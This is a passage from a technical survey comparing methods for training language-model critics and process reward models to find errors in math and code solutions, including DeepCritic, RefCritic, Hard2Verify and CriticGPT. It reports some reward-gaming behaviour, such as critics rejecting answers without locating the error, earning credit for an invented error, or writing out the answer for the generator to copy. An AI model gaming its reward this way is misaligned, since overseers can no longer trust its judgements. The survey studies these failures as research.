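Without the check, the critic reached more correct answers than before training but was no better at locating errors. The team's case studies suggest that this happens because the reference solution reveals the correct answer. The model can then reject a wrong solution without finding the error, and a critic trained on its critiques learns to do the same. Some of the unchecked critiques, for example, approve every step and then declare the final answer wrong.

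Even a strict filter lets some bad critiques through. Critic-CoT reports a manual check of 200 of its critiques of wrong solutions, in which about 85% identified both the first wrong step and why it was wrong. The other 15% or so had still led to a correct revision. RefCritic's filter was less strict, so its training data may well have been worse, but RefCritic reports no such count.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues raised a related worry earlier, in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (2024). They argued that a student model trained by a single teacher, usually GPT-4, also learns the teacher's mistakes. They collected critiques from four models and had GPT-4 rate each reported flaw, discard the bad reports and merge the rest. On two tests of critique ability, a 7B model trained on the 32,100 merged critiques beat models trained on datasets three to eight times larger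 by more than 20% on average.

That fits their explanation but doesn't rule out others, because the datasets also covered different tasks and Lan's team gave their four critics extra help, such as a description of the task and criteria for judging it. GPT-4 also made the final decision on every flaw, so the student could still learn any mistakes GPT-4 tended to make as a judge.

### Do the important words count too little?

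Another explanation blames the training objective. For each example critique, supervised fine-tuning minimises

loss = −[log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(last token)]

where p is the probability that the critic assigns to each token after reading the problem, the solution and the critique so far. *SWE-Critix* (2026), which trains a model to judge the work of coding agents, uses this standard form for its supervised stage. Every token has the same weight. In a critique of 500 tokens, perhaps 20 identify the error, while the rest restate the solution and approve the sound steps. The worry is that a student could do well on the 480 and remain vague about the 20.

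Although the loss weights every token equally, tokens that the critic already predicts well have little influence because they add almost nothing to it. Suppose a critique has 480 routine tokens, each predicted with probability 0.95, and 20 tokens that identify the error, each predicted with probability 0.05. The routine tokens then add about 25 to the loss and the other 20 add about 60, which is most of the total.

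Equal token weighting can't by itself explain why reinforcement learning does better, because GRPO also spreads one advantage evenly over the whole critique. ThinkPRM's success is another reason to doubt this explanation, since it came with only 625 "incorrect" labels in about a million tokens of critiques. None of these experiments varies the token weights, so the explanation remains a conjecture, and a fairly weak one.

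### Critiques written with the answer in view

A teacher given the answer to the cosine problem, 152, can tell that the solution is wrong from its final answer alone. Its critique can therefore sound more confident than its checking of the steps justifies. A student trained on such critiques sees only the problem and the solution, so it may learn the confident tone without being able to support it, and then invent errors.

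CTRL's supervised critic learned to imitate critiques based on test results it couldn't see. That may be why it became harsh, but it may also have become harsh simply because most of those critiques rejected the program.

SCRIT provides the only direct test of whether hidden information, in this case a reference solution, harms the critic. It compared training on critiques written with and without the reference, for the same set of problems and solutions. With up to 170,000 training examples, the critic trained on critiques written with references reached an F1 of 45.1 for locating the first wrong step, while the other levelled off at about 38.7. Without a reference, the model tended to approve wrong solutions. At least in this setting, the benefit of better critiques outweighed any harm from hidden information.

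The harm may depend on whether the student can work out the missing information. A 72B model can often solve the problem and so recover much of what the reference contained. It is much harder to predict exactly how a program will fail by reading it, particularly within CTRL's limit of 768 tokens. Another SCRIT result fits this idea. Training on easier problems gave an F1 of 42.3, compared with 38.1 for harder ones, but this may also be because the critiques of harder problems contained more mistakes.

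### Unfamiliar solutions and unfamiliar critiques

A supervised critic may be given solutions unlike those in its training data. SCRIT's experiments suggest that the choice of model used to write the training solutions makes little difference. F1 was between 39.2 and 40.9 when all the solutions came from one model, and 40.2 when they came from a mixture of seven.

The kind of error matters much more. The team also inserted errors into correct solutions and trained on critiques of the altered solutions. Correct answers after critique fell to 49.0%, below the untrained model's 53.0%. The inserted errors were mostly simple, such as arithmetic slips and mixed-up variables, while real errors are more varied and subtle. RL4F's supervised critic had also learned from artificial mistakes and failed in much the same way.

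Critic-CoT's results are more mixed. Its team trained one critic on only the first batch, GPT-4 Turbo's critiques of another model's solutions, and another on only the second batch, the student's critiques of its own solutions.

| Training data | Wrong solutions flagged | Flags that were right | MATH-500 before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 93.7% | 64.6% | 53.2% | 41.2% |
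| Second batch | 45.8% | 79.7% | 57.2% | 57.4% |
| Both | 73.7% | 66.1% | 57.6% | 57.8% |

The critic trained on the first batch caught nearly every wrong solution but raised so many false alarms that revision lowered its score by 12 points. Training on its own solutions avoided this. But the two batches also differ in who wrote most of the critiques, so the experiment can't show whether unfamiliar solutions or unfamiliar critiques caused the problem.

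Supervised training on unfamiliar critiques could also cause errors. In training, the critic always continues a good critique, but in use it continues its own text, which may already contain a misjudged step. Khalifa's team noticed that once ThinkPRM has called a step incorrect, it is more likely to call later steps incorrect. Reinforcement learning should help because it uses the critic's own critiques. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) similarly argues for adding reinforcement learning after a supervised stage, because the supervised examples cover too few situations. Still, R1-Qwen-14B became a good judge by imitating critiques from a different model, QwQ, so unfamiliar text is not always a serious obstacle.

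### Advice that nobody has tried out

Imitation also doesn't teach the critic whether a generator can act on its advice. If both critiques pass the filter, the critic learns to write "review your trigonometric identities" as readily as "use cos θ = cos (360° − θ)".

The natural remedy is to keep only the critiques that led to a successful revision. Critique-RL's supervised critic learned from such critiques and did help on MATH, but its generator had also practised revising. Critic-CoT's critiques had all passed this kind of test, yet revision raised the number of correct answers on MATH-500 by only one, so the remedy isn't sufficient. A fair experiment would train one critic on critiques with correct verdicts and another on critiques that led to successful revisions, then pair both with the same generator. None of these teams did that, so the remedy's effect on supervised critics is unproven.

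### A preference for familiar solutions

Critics may also judge a solution partly by how familiar it looks. Tian, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectify Evaluation Preference*, later published at the AAAI conference, measured familiarity by perplexity, which shows how predictable a model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token 1/4, the perplexity is 4. A low perplexity means the solution resembles what the critic might have written.

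To separate familiarity from correctness, the team had three small models, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, solve the same problems. They kept 630 sets of three solutions that all reached the same final answer, half of them right and half wrong. Each model then judged all the solutions. The team calculated a balance score in percentage points:

balance = share of wrong solutions accepted − share of right solutions rejected

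A positive score means the critic is too lenient, and a negative score means it is too harsh. Qwen scored +66.0 on its own solutions but only +2.5 on Mistral's. Llama scored +17.8 on its own and −30.5 on Mistral's. Both were more lenient with their own solutions than with Mistral's, but Llama was about as lenient with Qwen's solutions as with its own, and Mistral accepted nearly everything.

The link with perplexity is more consistent. For each critic, the team sorted the solutions into ten groups by perplexity. The balance score fell as perplexity rose, and the trend was statistically significant for all three critics. This is a correlation, and Mistral's solutions may also have been harder to follow for reasons other than unfamiliar wording. But it suggests that a critic could easily use familiar text as a shortcut for judging a solution correct. Tian's team argue that this shortcut interferes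 with supervised training, because the student can't tell whether an example is labeled "correct" for its sound reasoning or its familiar text.

Their remedy changes GRPO by multiplying each critique's advantage by a weight:

- If the critique accepts the solution, the weight is the solution's perplexity divided by the group average.
- If the critique rejects the solution, the weight is the group average divided by the solution's perplexity.

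The averages cover critiques in the same batch that gave the same verdict on solutions with the same true label. If the average is 2, accepting a solution with a perplexity of 3 gets a weight of 1.5. The critic therefore learns most when it accepts an unfamiliar solution or rejects a familiar one. The weight also applies to negative advantages, so the critic learns more from such a verdict even when it is wrong. The team also averages the loss separately over right and wrong solutions, so that neither kind dominates.

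The results for the Qwen critic were:

| Training | Balance on Qwen's solutions | Balance on Mistral's solutions | Judgement accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +66.0 | +2.5 | 64.7% | 26.6 |
| Supervised | +16.2 | −33.0 | 69.0% | 24.6 |
| GRPO | −22.9 | −51.8 | 74.8% | 38.0 |
| GRPO with perplexity weights | −9.8 | −28.3 | 79.8% | 42.2 |

Tian and colleagues emphasise how far the scores are from zero. By that measure, ordinary GRPO is no better than no training, because it makes the critic too harsh. The gap between the two columns is a better measure of favouritism. It was 64 points before training, 49 after supervised training, 29 after GRPO and 18 with the perplexity weights. For the Llama critic, supervised training barely changed the gap between its own solutions and Mistral's (from 48 to 45). GRPO reduced that gap to 10, while the new perplexity weights reduced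 it only to 20.

Supervised training therefore seems to make a critic stricter overall while leaving much of its preference for familiar solutions in place. This could help explain why supervised training fails, but the preference may have shrunk under GRPO just because those critics had become better judges.

### Reinforcement learning on the same problems

Tian's experiments also compare supervised training with reinforcement learning on three models. Models trained by reinforcement learning were clearly better at locating errors. Averaged over the four parts of ProcessBench, F1 for Qwen was 38.0 with reinforcement learning and 24.6 with supervised training. The corresponding scores were 38.9 and 27.7 for Llama, and 27.1 and 21.2 for Mistral.

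The comparison is uneven, however. GRPO ran for 400 steps with 128 solutions per step and five critiques of each, or about 256,000 critiques. Three passes over the 5,760 training solutions would give the supervised critic about 17,000. GRPO also gave a higher reward for naming the first wrong step, using labels from a strong process reward model, while the supervised critic imitated annotations by GPT-4o. Some of GRPO's lead may therefore come from better labels and more computation.

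*LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) trains critics that compare answers to questions about images, using the same number of comparisons, 40,000, for supervised training and for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning without any supervised stage gave the best result. The amount of computation still differed, because reinforcement learning has the critic write several new outputs for each example.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), which does not study critics, argues that many reported weaknesses of supervised training come from restricted data and not from the objective. It finds that supervised training with suitable data can generalise as well as reinforcement learning or better. ThinkPRM's and SCRIT's experiments with filters also suggest that the data matters. Settling the question for critics would require comparing the two methods with matched labels, data and computation,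 which none of these studies does.

### Does the base model decide?

A simpler explanation is that supervised training works when the model can already reason at length and fails when it can't. ThinkPRM and Self-Critique Fine-Tuning both started from reasoning models, and Khalifa's team credit much of their success to that. *SWE-Critix* chose its base model partly because that model could already reason.

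Reasoning in the critique helps. A version of Critic-CoT trained to label each step without explanation caught only 35.9% of the wrong solutions on MATH-500, compared with 73.7% for the full version. But supervised training can still work on models that don't already reason at length. Critic-CoT's base model was an ordinary chat model that learned to reason through solutions from the training examples. SCRIT also started from an ordinary chat model, which became better at locating errors. Supervised training improved the verdicts of all three of Tian's small chat models too, and for Mistral, which began close to guessing, it did about as well as GRPO (68.3% against 68.4%).

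Starting from a reasoning model doesn't guarantee success either. RefCritic's supervised reasoning critic barely helped its generator, even though it started from R1-Qwen-14B, the same base model as the best ThinkPRM critic. So the base model can't be the reason one experiment looks like a failure and the other like a success. The two teams filtered their critiques differently and measured different things. Giving ThinkPRM's critiques to a generator would show whether checking every step in the training examples also produces advice that the generator can use.

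## DeepCritic and process reward models: do labels on single steps find errors better?

ThinkPRM got better results by keeping only critiques whose judgement of every step matched a human label. Labels on single steps can also train a model directly, which is how a process reward model (PRM) learns to score steps. A critic can learn from these labels through reinforcement learning if it is rewarded for naming the first wrong step, not just for a correct verdict. In the cosine solution, such a critic would get no reward for blaming step 3. Step labels should therefore make it harder to earn a reward without finding the error, as long as the labels are right.

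### Labels from people and labels from restarts

Annotators for PRM800K, the dataset that ThinkPRM's team drew on, read solutions to MATH problems and marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which introduced the dataset, reports 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. According to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), only about 5% of the data came from randomly chosen solutions. For the rest, the PRM800K team ranked solutions with its current PRM and gave annotators the most convincing wrong ones. This focuses expensive human labeling on subtle errors, but all the solutions came from one generator and all the problems from MATH.

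A cheaper method needs the final answer but no annotators. A program cuts the solution off after a given step, and a generator finishes it several times. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used eight restarts per step and labelled the step correct if at least one of them reached the right answer. Applied to the cosine solution, with invented counts, the method might give this:

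| Restart after | Restarts that reach 152 | Label | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0: the cosine repeats every 360° | 7 of 8 | Correct | Correct |
| Step 1: cos 568° = cos 208° | 6 of 8 | Correct | Correct |
| Step 2: the false identity | 2 of 8 | Correct | Wrong |
| Step 3: cos (−28°) = cos 28° | 0 of 8 | Wrong | Correct |

Two restarts from step 2 succeed, perhaps because the generator checks the sign of cos 208° and corrects itself, so the false identity is labeled "correct". Every restart from step 3 keeps 28° and fails, so a true statement about even functions is labeled as the error. A model trained on this label would learn to report errors in correct steps.

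Let q be the chance that a single restart succeeds. The step gets the label "wrong" only if all eight restarts fail, which has probability

(1 − q)⁸

If q is 10%, the chance that every attempt fails is 43%. So a wrong step from which the generator recovers one time in ten gets the label "correct" 57% of the time. A correct step in a problem so hard that the generator solves it only one time in ten gets the label "wrong" 43% of the time. Requiring more than one success would catch more of the wrong steps but mislabel more of the correct ones. Zhang's team got worse results as they raised the threshold.

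According to Zhang and colleagues, the problem arises because restarts measure how likely a solution is to reach the right answer from a given point, while a PRM is supposed to judge whether the step itself is correct. Some restarts also reach the right answer through further faulty steps, which is common on olympiad problems.

Two checks from outside mathematics suggest how often automatic labels are wrong. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses restarts to label the reasoning behind software tests. People inspected 450 of these labels and corrected 46, or about 10%. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a language model labels the steps of a system that searches for information and answers questions. Its labels agreed with human ones 84% of the time on a sample of 50 attempts. In a separate comparison with a frontier model, agreement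 was strong on answers but low on intermediate reasoning, where kappa was 0.12 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The reasoning labels recorded whether a step added useful information, which is more subjective than whether a line of algebra is correct.

*ScalePRM* (2025) has a model check each step many times independently, then combines the judgements into a label. This requires neither people nor known answers. Combining the judgements should remove random mistakes, but probably not the ones the model makes every time.

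### What different labels teach a process reward model

Zhang's team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on labels from restarts, from a model judge (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) and from people. The first two rows use the same solutions and differ only in their labels. The scores are F1 on the four parts of ProcessBench.

| Source of labels | Training samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
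|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Human labels gave the best result with less than a third of the data. They also worked on olympiad problems, although PRM800K contains none. Restarts did best on grade-school problems and badly on olympiad ones, as expected from the arithmetic above. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on restarts accepted only 41.3% of the sound solutions, compared with 97.1% for the one trained on the judge's labels. It had probably learned from many correct steps that were labeled "wrong" because the generator couldn't finish the problem.

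The ranking reverses when the PRMs are used to pick the best of eight solutions. The PRM trained on restarts averaged 65.9% over seven tests, compared with 65.3% for the one trained on the judge's labels and 64.9% for the one trained on human labels. Majority voting beat all three, with 66.2%. This test counts only the final answer, so it favours a PRM that predicts whether the answer is right. Zhang and colleagues found that several published PRMs gave their lowest score to the last step, where the answer usually stands, in more than 40% of solutions. Those PRMs scored the outcome more than the process, so their success at choosing answers doesn't show that they can find errors.

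To fix this, the team kept a solution only if the restarts and the model judge agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels. The team then used this filter to train the PRMs it released. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5 and the 72-billion-parameter version scored 78.3, both well above the 56.5 of a PRM trained only on human labels.

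The two process reward models (PRMs) did best on solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. The 7-billion-parameter PRM found the error in 53.9% of these, averaged over the four parts of ProcessBench, and the PRM trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%. A judgement reward based on the final answer misleads a critic on these same solutions.

### DeepCritic: checking the first check

*DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used step labels to train a critic that explains its judgements. The critic started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. In the researchers' view, critiques from such models merely repeat the solution's reasoning and then approve it.

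Their training began with about 4,500 supervised examples, which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote in three passes:

1. It critiqued one step at a time, with the whole solution in view.
2. It wrote a second critique of each step, which either checked the step in a different way or looked for faults in the first critique.
3. It merged the two into one long critique.

The team kept a solution only if the second judgement of every step matched the human label in PRM800K. In the remaining data, the first judgement was wrong on 565 of the 4,100 incorrect steps and 738 of the 23,706 correct ones, and the second judgement fixed all of these mistakes. About 5% of the step critiques therefore show a critic correcting its own mistake, which ordinary examples of good critiques seldom show.

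One of the paper's examples shows what this training changes and what can't be checked with step labels. The problem asks for the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. The solution calls the first integer x, so the sum is 4x + 12, and sets this equal to y². Step 2 rewrites the equation as 4x = (y − 2)(y + 2) − 8 and concludes that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The paper marks this step as wrong. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct copied the step and approved it, adding only that the equation and the divisibility reasoning were correct. The trained critic worked through the algebra, concluded that y only has to be even, and rejected the step's claim as too strong.

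The trained critic named the step that the paper marks as wrong, but its reason is false because it ignores that x is even. If y is 4, for example, x is 1 and the four integers are odd. For x to be even, y must be 2 more than a multiple of 4, so y − 2 and y + 2 are both divisible by 4, as step 2 claims. In the smallest solution, 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36, y is 6 and the two factors are 4 and 8. At worst, step 2 fails to justify a true claim. The error the trained critic reported doesn't exist, but a reward for naming the right step would still have given it full credit.

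### Supervised training, then two kinds of labels

The team next trained the critic with GRPO. A critique earned a reward of 1 if it correctly identified the first wrong step, or correctly reported that there was none, and 0 otherwise. One version used 40,700 human-labelled solutions from PRM800K, and the other used 14,200 solutions with labels from restarts, under a stricter rule than Zhang's. A step counted as the first wrong one only if all restarts from it and from every later step failed, and more than half of the restarts from each earlier step succeeded. The team discarded wrong solutions that didn't fit this pattern. It would have discarded the cosine solution above, because two of the eight restarts from step 2 succeeded, and the rule requires either none or more than half.

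The table gives F1 for finding the first wrong step on three tests. The ProcessBench column averages its four parts.

| Critic | MR-GSM8K | PRM800K test set | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 48.1 | 25.6 | 32.7 |
| After supervised training | 67.1 | 48.0 | 52.4 |
| Then reinforcement learning, restart labels | 77.2 | 55.9 | 61.9 |
| Or then reinforcement learning, human labels | 77.3 | 60.1 | 66.3 |
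| R1-Qwen-7B, untrained | 77.9 | 57.4 | 61.3 |

Supervised training accounted for more than half of the total gain on ProcessBench, so it again worked when every step of the training examples had to pass a check. Reinforcement learning added another 14 points with human labels and almost 10 with restart labels.

The critic trained on human labels scored higher, but it had almost three times as many labels, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of label quality from that of quantity. Its lead was 7 points on the part of ProcessBench drawn from MATH, which is also the source of PRM800K's problems, and between 3 and 4 points on the other parts. Automatic labels look much better here than in Zhang's experiment. The stricter rule probably helped, and the critic had already learned to check steps before it saw any automatic labels.

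The last row shows R1-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model of the same size with no critic training. It did about as well as the version trained on restart labels. It scored 3.7 points lower than the version trained on human labels, averaged over all six test sets that Yang's team used. When both models took a majority vote over eight critiques, the gap shrank to 0.6 points.

### Did better error finding lead to better repairs?

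Yang and colleagues had two generators revise the solutions that a critic had flagged. On MATH-500, using the critic trained on human labels raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 74.0% to 77.2% and that of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct from 77.0% to 82.0%. With the untrained critic, both generators got slightly worse. With the trained critic, the 7B model fixed about 18% of its wrong solutions and spoiled about 2% of its right ones, while the 72B model fixed 30% and spoiled 3%.

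The 7-billion-parameter critic improved the work of a model ten times its size, which is a good result, but the experiment lacks a control in which the generators revise flagged solutions without a critique. The team also didn't test the supervised critic or the one trained on restart labels this way, so the effect of the labels on the advice is unknown. On the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the gains were three problems out of 60 for the smaller generator and two for the larger.

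The highest scores on MATH-500, 80.0% and 83.4%, came from R1-Qwen-7B as the critic. Yang's team rightly set them apart, because the model was prompted to stop at the first wrong step but often continued to the end of the problem and wrote out the correct answer, which the generator could then copy. A critic could also earn RefCritic's refinement reward this way. R1-Qwen-7B did it without being rewarded for it, and this gave it better refinement scores than a critic trained to find errors.

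### RefCritic's results without step labels

RefCritic's training used only the correctness of final answers, yet Tang and colleagues report that their critics find errors better than models trained on step labels. The last column of the table gives the ProcessBench averages from their comparison. The column before it shows how well each starting model did when prompted, before any critic training.

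| Model | Starting point | Step labels in training | Starting point's score | Trained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B" | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Human | 19.9 | 56.5 |
| SCRIT-72B | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Written by the model | 60.2 | 50.0 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | R1-Qwen-14B | Human, used as a filter | 68.8 | 63.3 |
| DeepCritic-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Human | 32.7 | 65.6 |
| RefCritic | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | None | 49.7 | 68.0 |
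| RefCritic | R1-Qwen-14B | None | 68.8 | 77.1 |

The first row of the table has the wrong name. Its scores match those that Zheng and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, a PRM they trained on PRM800K alone. The released Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Zhang's team trained on filtered labels, scores 73.5. That is 5.5 points above the first RefCritic critic, which has twice as many parameters and writes thousands of tokens for every check. The second RefCritic critic beats the 7-billion-parameter PRM but is just behind the 72-billion-parameter one, which scores 78.3. With the correct score in the table, the claim that RefCritic outperforms models trained on step labels holds for only one of its two critics, and only against the smaller PRM.

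The starting points also explain much of the ranking. Before any critic training, the reasoning model R1-Qwen-14B scores 68.8, slightly more than RefCritic's trained chat model of the same size, and the 7B version scores 67.5. Yang's team measured 61.3 for the same 7B model, a difference of 6.2 points between papers. The 2.4-point gap between DeepCritic and RefCritic's chat model is therefore too small to show which kind of training is better.

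ThinkPRM and SCRIT scored lower than the models they were trained from, although both had improved in their own teams' tests. Tang's team used ProcessBench's standard prompt, which may have lowered the scores of critics trained on another format. The team then used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to identify which step each critique had marked as wrong, which could have introduced mistakes.

The fairest comparison is between each RefCritic critic and the same model before training. The chat model gained 18.3 points and the reasoning model 8.3. These gains are among the best evidence that rewarding verdicts can teach a critic to find errors, because neither of RefCritic's rewards depended on naming a step. The reasoning critic's F1 on the OlympiadBench part was 72.3. Even if it accepted every sound solution, it must have named the right step in at least 57% of the flawed ones, which it couldn't have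 done by guessing. Tang's team doesn't report ProcessBench scores for the supervised stage or for training with the judgement reward alone, so the contribution of each stage is unclear.

A critic can therefore learn to locate errors without step labels, but step labels may still be useful. DeepCritic scored 33 points higher than its starting model, and the released 7-billion-parameter PRM gained more than 50, though both started much lower and had more room to improve. To find out whether step labels work better, someone would have to train the same model twice by reinforcement learning on the same solutions, once rewarding only the verdict and once requiring the correct step. The comparison would be especially useful on solutions with a right answer and a wrong step.

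### When a score is enough

PRMs and critics are also good for different things. A PRM only has to read a solution, while a critic also has to write a long critique, so a PRM check takes far less compute. When filtering millions of solutions, that saving could easily matter more than a few points of F1.

Step scores are also convenient for guided search. Restart labels may suit this use better than error finding, because a search needs an estimate of the chance of success from a given point. Zhang's team found that the best way to score a whole solution depends on the labels. The last step's score worked best with restart labels, while multiplying the step scores or taking the lowest worked better with human or model-judged labels.

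But the generator can't learn from a low score on step 2 that the identity lacks a minus sign. A critic's explanation can help the generator fix the error, and a reader can check the explanation, as with DeepCritic's false reason about divisibility. A PRM could have flagged the same step for an equally bad reason, but its score wouldn't have shown that reason.

### Critiquing each step as it is written

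*Stepwise Think-Critique* aims to provide written reasons with less computation. A single model with 1.5 billion parameters writes one step of its solution, then a short justification and a score of 1 or 0 for that step, and then the next step. It learned the format from 5,056 solutions with critiques by GPT-5. The reinforcement stage rewarded the critiques only if the final score correctly marked the answer as right or wrong, so it did not directly reward the scores for earlier steps.

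The judgements of those earlier steps improved anyway. The scores below cover every step, not only the first wrong one, so they aren't comparable with ProcessBench scores.

| Training | Sound steps accepted | Wrong steps flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 94.3% | 31.1% | 45.9 |
| Then reinforcement learning without the critique reward | 93.9% | 31.6% | 46.4 |
| Then reinforcement learning with the critique reward | 85.1% | 57.3% | 67.4 |

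The middle row is a control that RefCritic's ProcessBench results lack. Learning to solve problems better barely improved the critiques, while rewarding the final judgement improved them greatly. This result, from a much smaller model, agrees with RefCritic's. However, GPT-5-mini rather than humans labelled the steps, and its labels matched those of Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, on 88% of the steps in one of the five tests.

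The paper also compares the model with seven PRMs on the same solutions. The best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 65.9, which was 1.5 points below the model, even with its threshold tuned separately for each test. This lead isn't conclusive, because the model was judging its own solutions, and their steps were much shorter than those most PRMs are designed for. The model couldn't be tested on ProcessBench because it was too small to produce the required output reliably.

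The combined approach used about 28% less computation than solving first and then running a PRM of the same size, and about 75% less than with a PRM of 7 or 8 billion parameters. But writing critiques didn't help the model solve problems. It got 48.4% right on average with them and 48.5% when a different prompt switched them off. The model also still approved more than half of the wrong final answers in its critiques. In one solution, it converted 3 megaparsecs to 3,000 parsecs instead of 3 million and missed the mistake in its critique.

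### Harder tests and stronger models

None of these critics was ever among the best models on ProcessBench, where OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 in 2024 with only a prompt. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *Hard2Verify*, from recent olympiad problems. It contains 200 solutions written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Annotators, most of them with graduate training in mathematics, spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps, of which 780 were wrong.

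Almost four fifths of the solutions are to open-ended problems, mostly proofs, so a critic usually can't find errors by solving the problem and comparing final answers. The standard is also stricter than in ProcessBench, because a step counts as wrong if it relies on a claim without enough support. The scores below are F1 for finding the first wrong step. For the last column, the model had to label every step, and the first step it rejected counted as its answer.

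| Model | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify | Hard2Verify, labelling every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | – | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | – | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 39.3 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 32.5 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 58.0 | 2.5 | 7.3 |

These scores date from October 2025, and newer frontier models probably do better. The PRMs' scores fell by about 41 points, partly because the errors are subtler and partly because the standard changed. Training a PRM to predict whether a step leads to the right answer does little to make it reject a true claim with a weak proof.

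The weaker models failed mainly by approving nearly every step. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it only for a single input, and the open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the gap. Pandit and colleagues found that the models best at checking steps were roughly the same ones that are best at solving such problems. Even so, the three models that wrote the solutions were usually more accurate at judging their own steps than at writing them.

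Longer reasoning helped models judge individual steps. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased gpt-oss-120B's F1 on this task from 61.5 to 74.6 and gpt-oss-20B's from 59.7 to 70.9. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick checks by gpt-oss-20B hardly helped. These results give some support to Tang's view that RefCritic's longer critiques reflected more careful checking.

Pandit's team didn't test RefCritic or DeepCritic. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the starting model for the weaker RefCritic critic, scored 18.9 on Hard2Verify, compared with about 50 on ProcessBench. RefCritic's method couldn't train the model on such proof problems without changes, because a program needs a final answer to compute either of the method's two rewards, and a proof doesn't have one.

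## OpenAI's code critics, trained on human ratings

A summary, like a proof, has no final answer for a program to check. For work like this, OpenAI trained critics on ratings from people who read the critiques. People can also rate the explanation. For example, someone rating a critique of the cosine solution can mark it down for blaming step 3 even though its verdict is right.

### Supervised critics of summaries

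OpenAI's first critics were trained only to imitate criticisms written by people. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people read model-written summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and wrote specific criticisms of them. The critic learned from about 15,000 of these criticisms. In one example, the story is about a king called Minecraft Steve, and the summary describes the setting as a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the story is actually set in a video game.

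The team then asked people to list every flaw in a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw eight critiques by the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. Those with help listed about 50% more flaws, though most of the extra flaws were minor. They found flaws in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for those without help.

A longer list could also mean that people were accepting false critiques. To check this, the team had writers produce misleading summaries, each with a hidden flaw, and record the flaw. Assisted readers found 45% of these flaws, and unassisted readers found 27%. The writers judged 71% of the assisted readers' critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted readers', so the extra critiques were about as reliable as the rest.

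This supervised critic was useful, while those in RefCritic and CTRL barely helped their generators. One likely reason is that people wrote its training examples, so it wasn't copying a teacher model that had reached the right verdict by luck. Another is that the readers had eight critiques and could ignore the bad ones, whereas RefCritic's generator received only one.

Saunders and colleagues also looked for flaws that the model could recognise but not explain. The model wrote two summaries, and the team chose between them in two ways. In the first, the model predicted which summary was less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, it wrote a critique of each, and people judged how serious the reported flaws were. The first method picked better summaries, and its advantage did not shrink in larger models. The team concluded that the models had relevant knowledge that they couldn't or didn't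 put into their critiques.

The prediction may have relied on something other than flaws, though. The team suggest that a model could recognise the style of a writer whose summaries tend to attract criticism. The gap also appeared in logic puzzles but reversed in addition and reading comprehension, so it depends on the task.

### Planting a bug to create a known target

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, June 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based critic of Python code trained by reinforcement learning on human ratings. Contractors produced most of the training data by planting bugs in code written by ChatGPT.

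In one of the paper's illustrations, a contractor took a function that created n separate empty lists and changed it to create one list and repeat it n times. The output looked the same, but adding an item to any of the lists now added it to all of them. The contractor then wrote an explanation of the bug, as if they had found it in a code review. They were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the team didn't strictly enforce this.

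The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from their own explanation. They rated each from 1 to 7 on these questions:

- Did it point out the planted bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problem?
- Did it contain a nitpick, meaning a trivial complaint?
- Did it contain an invented error?
- Was it concise?
- How good was it overall, compared with the others?

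A reward model learned to predict the overall ranking, and PPO then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

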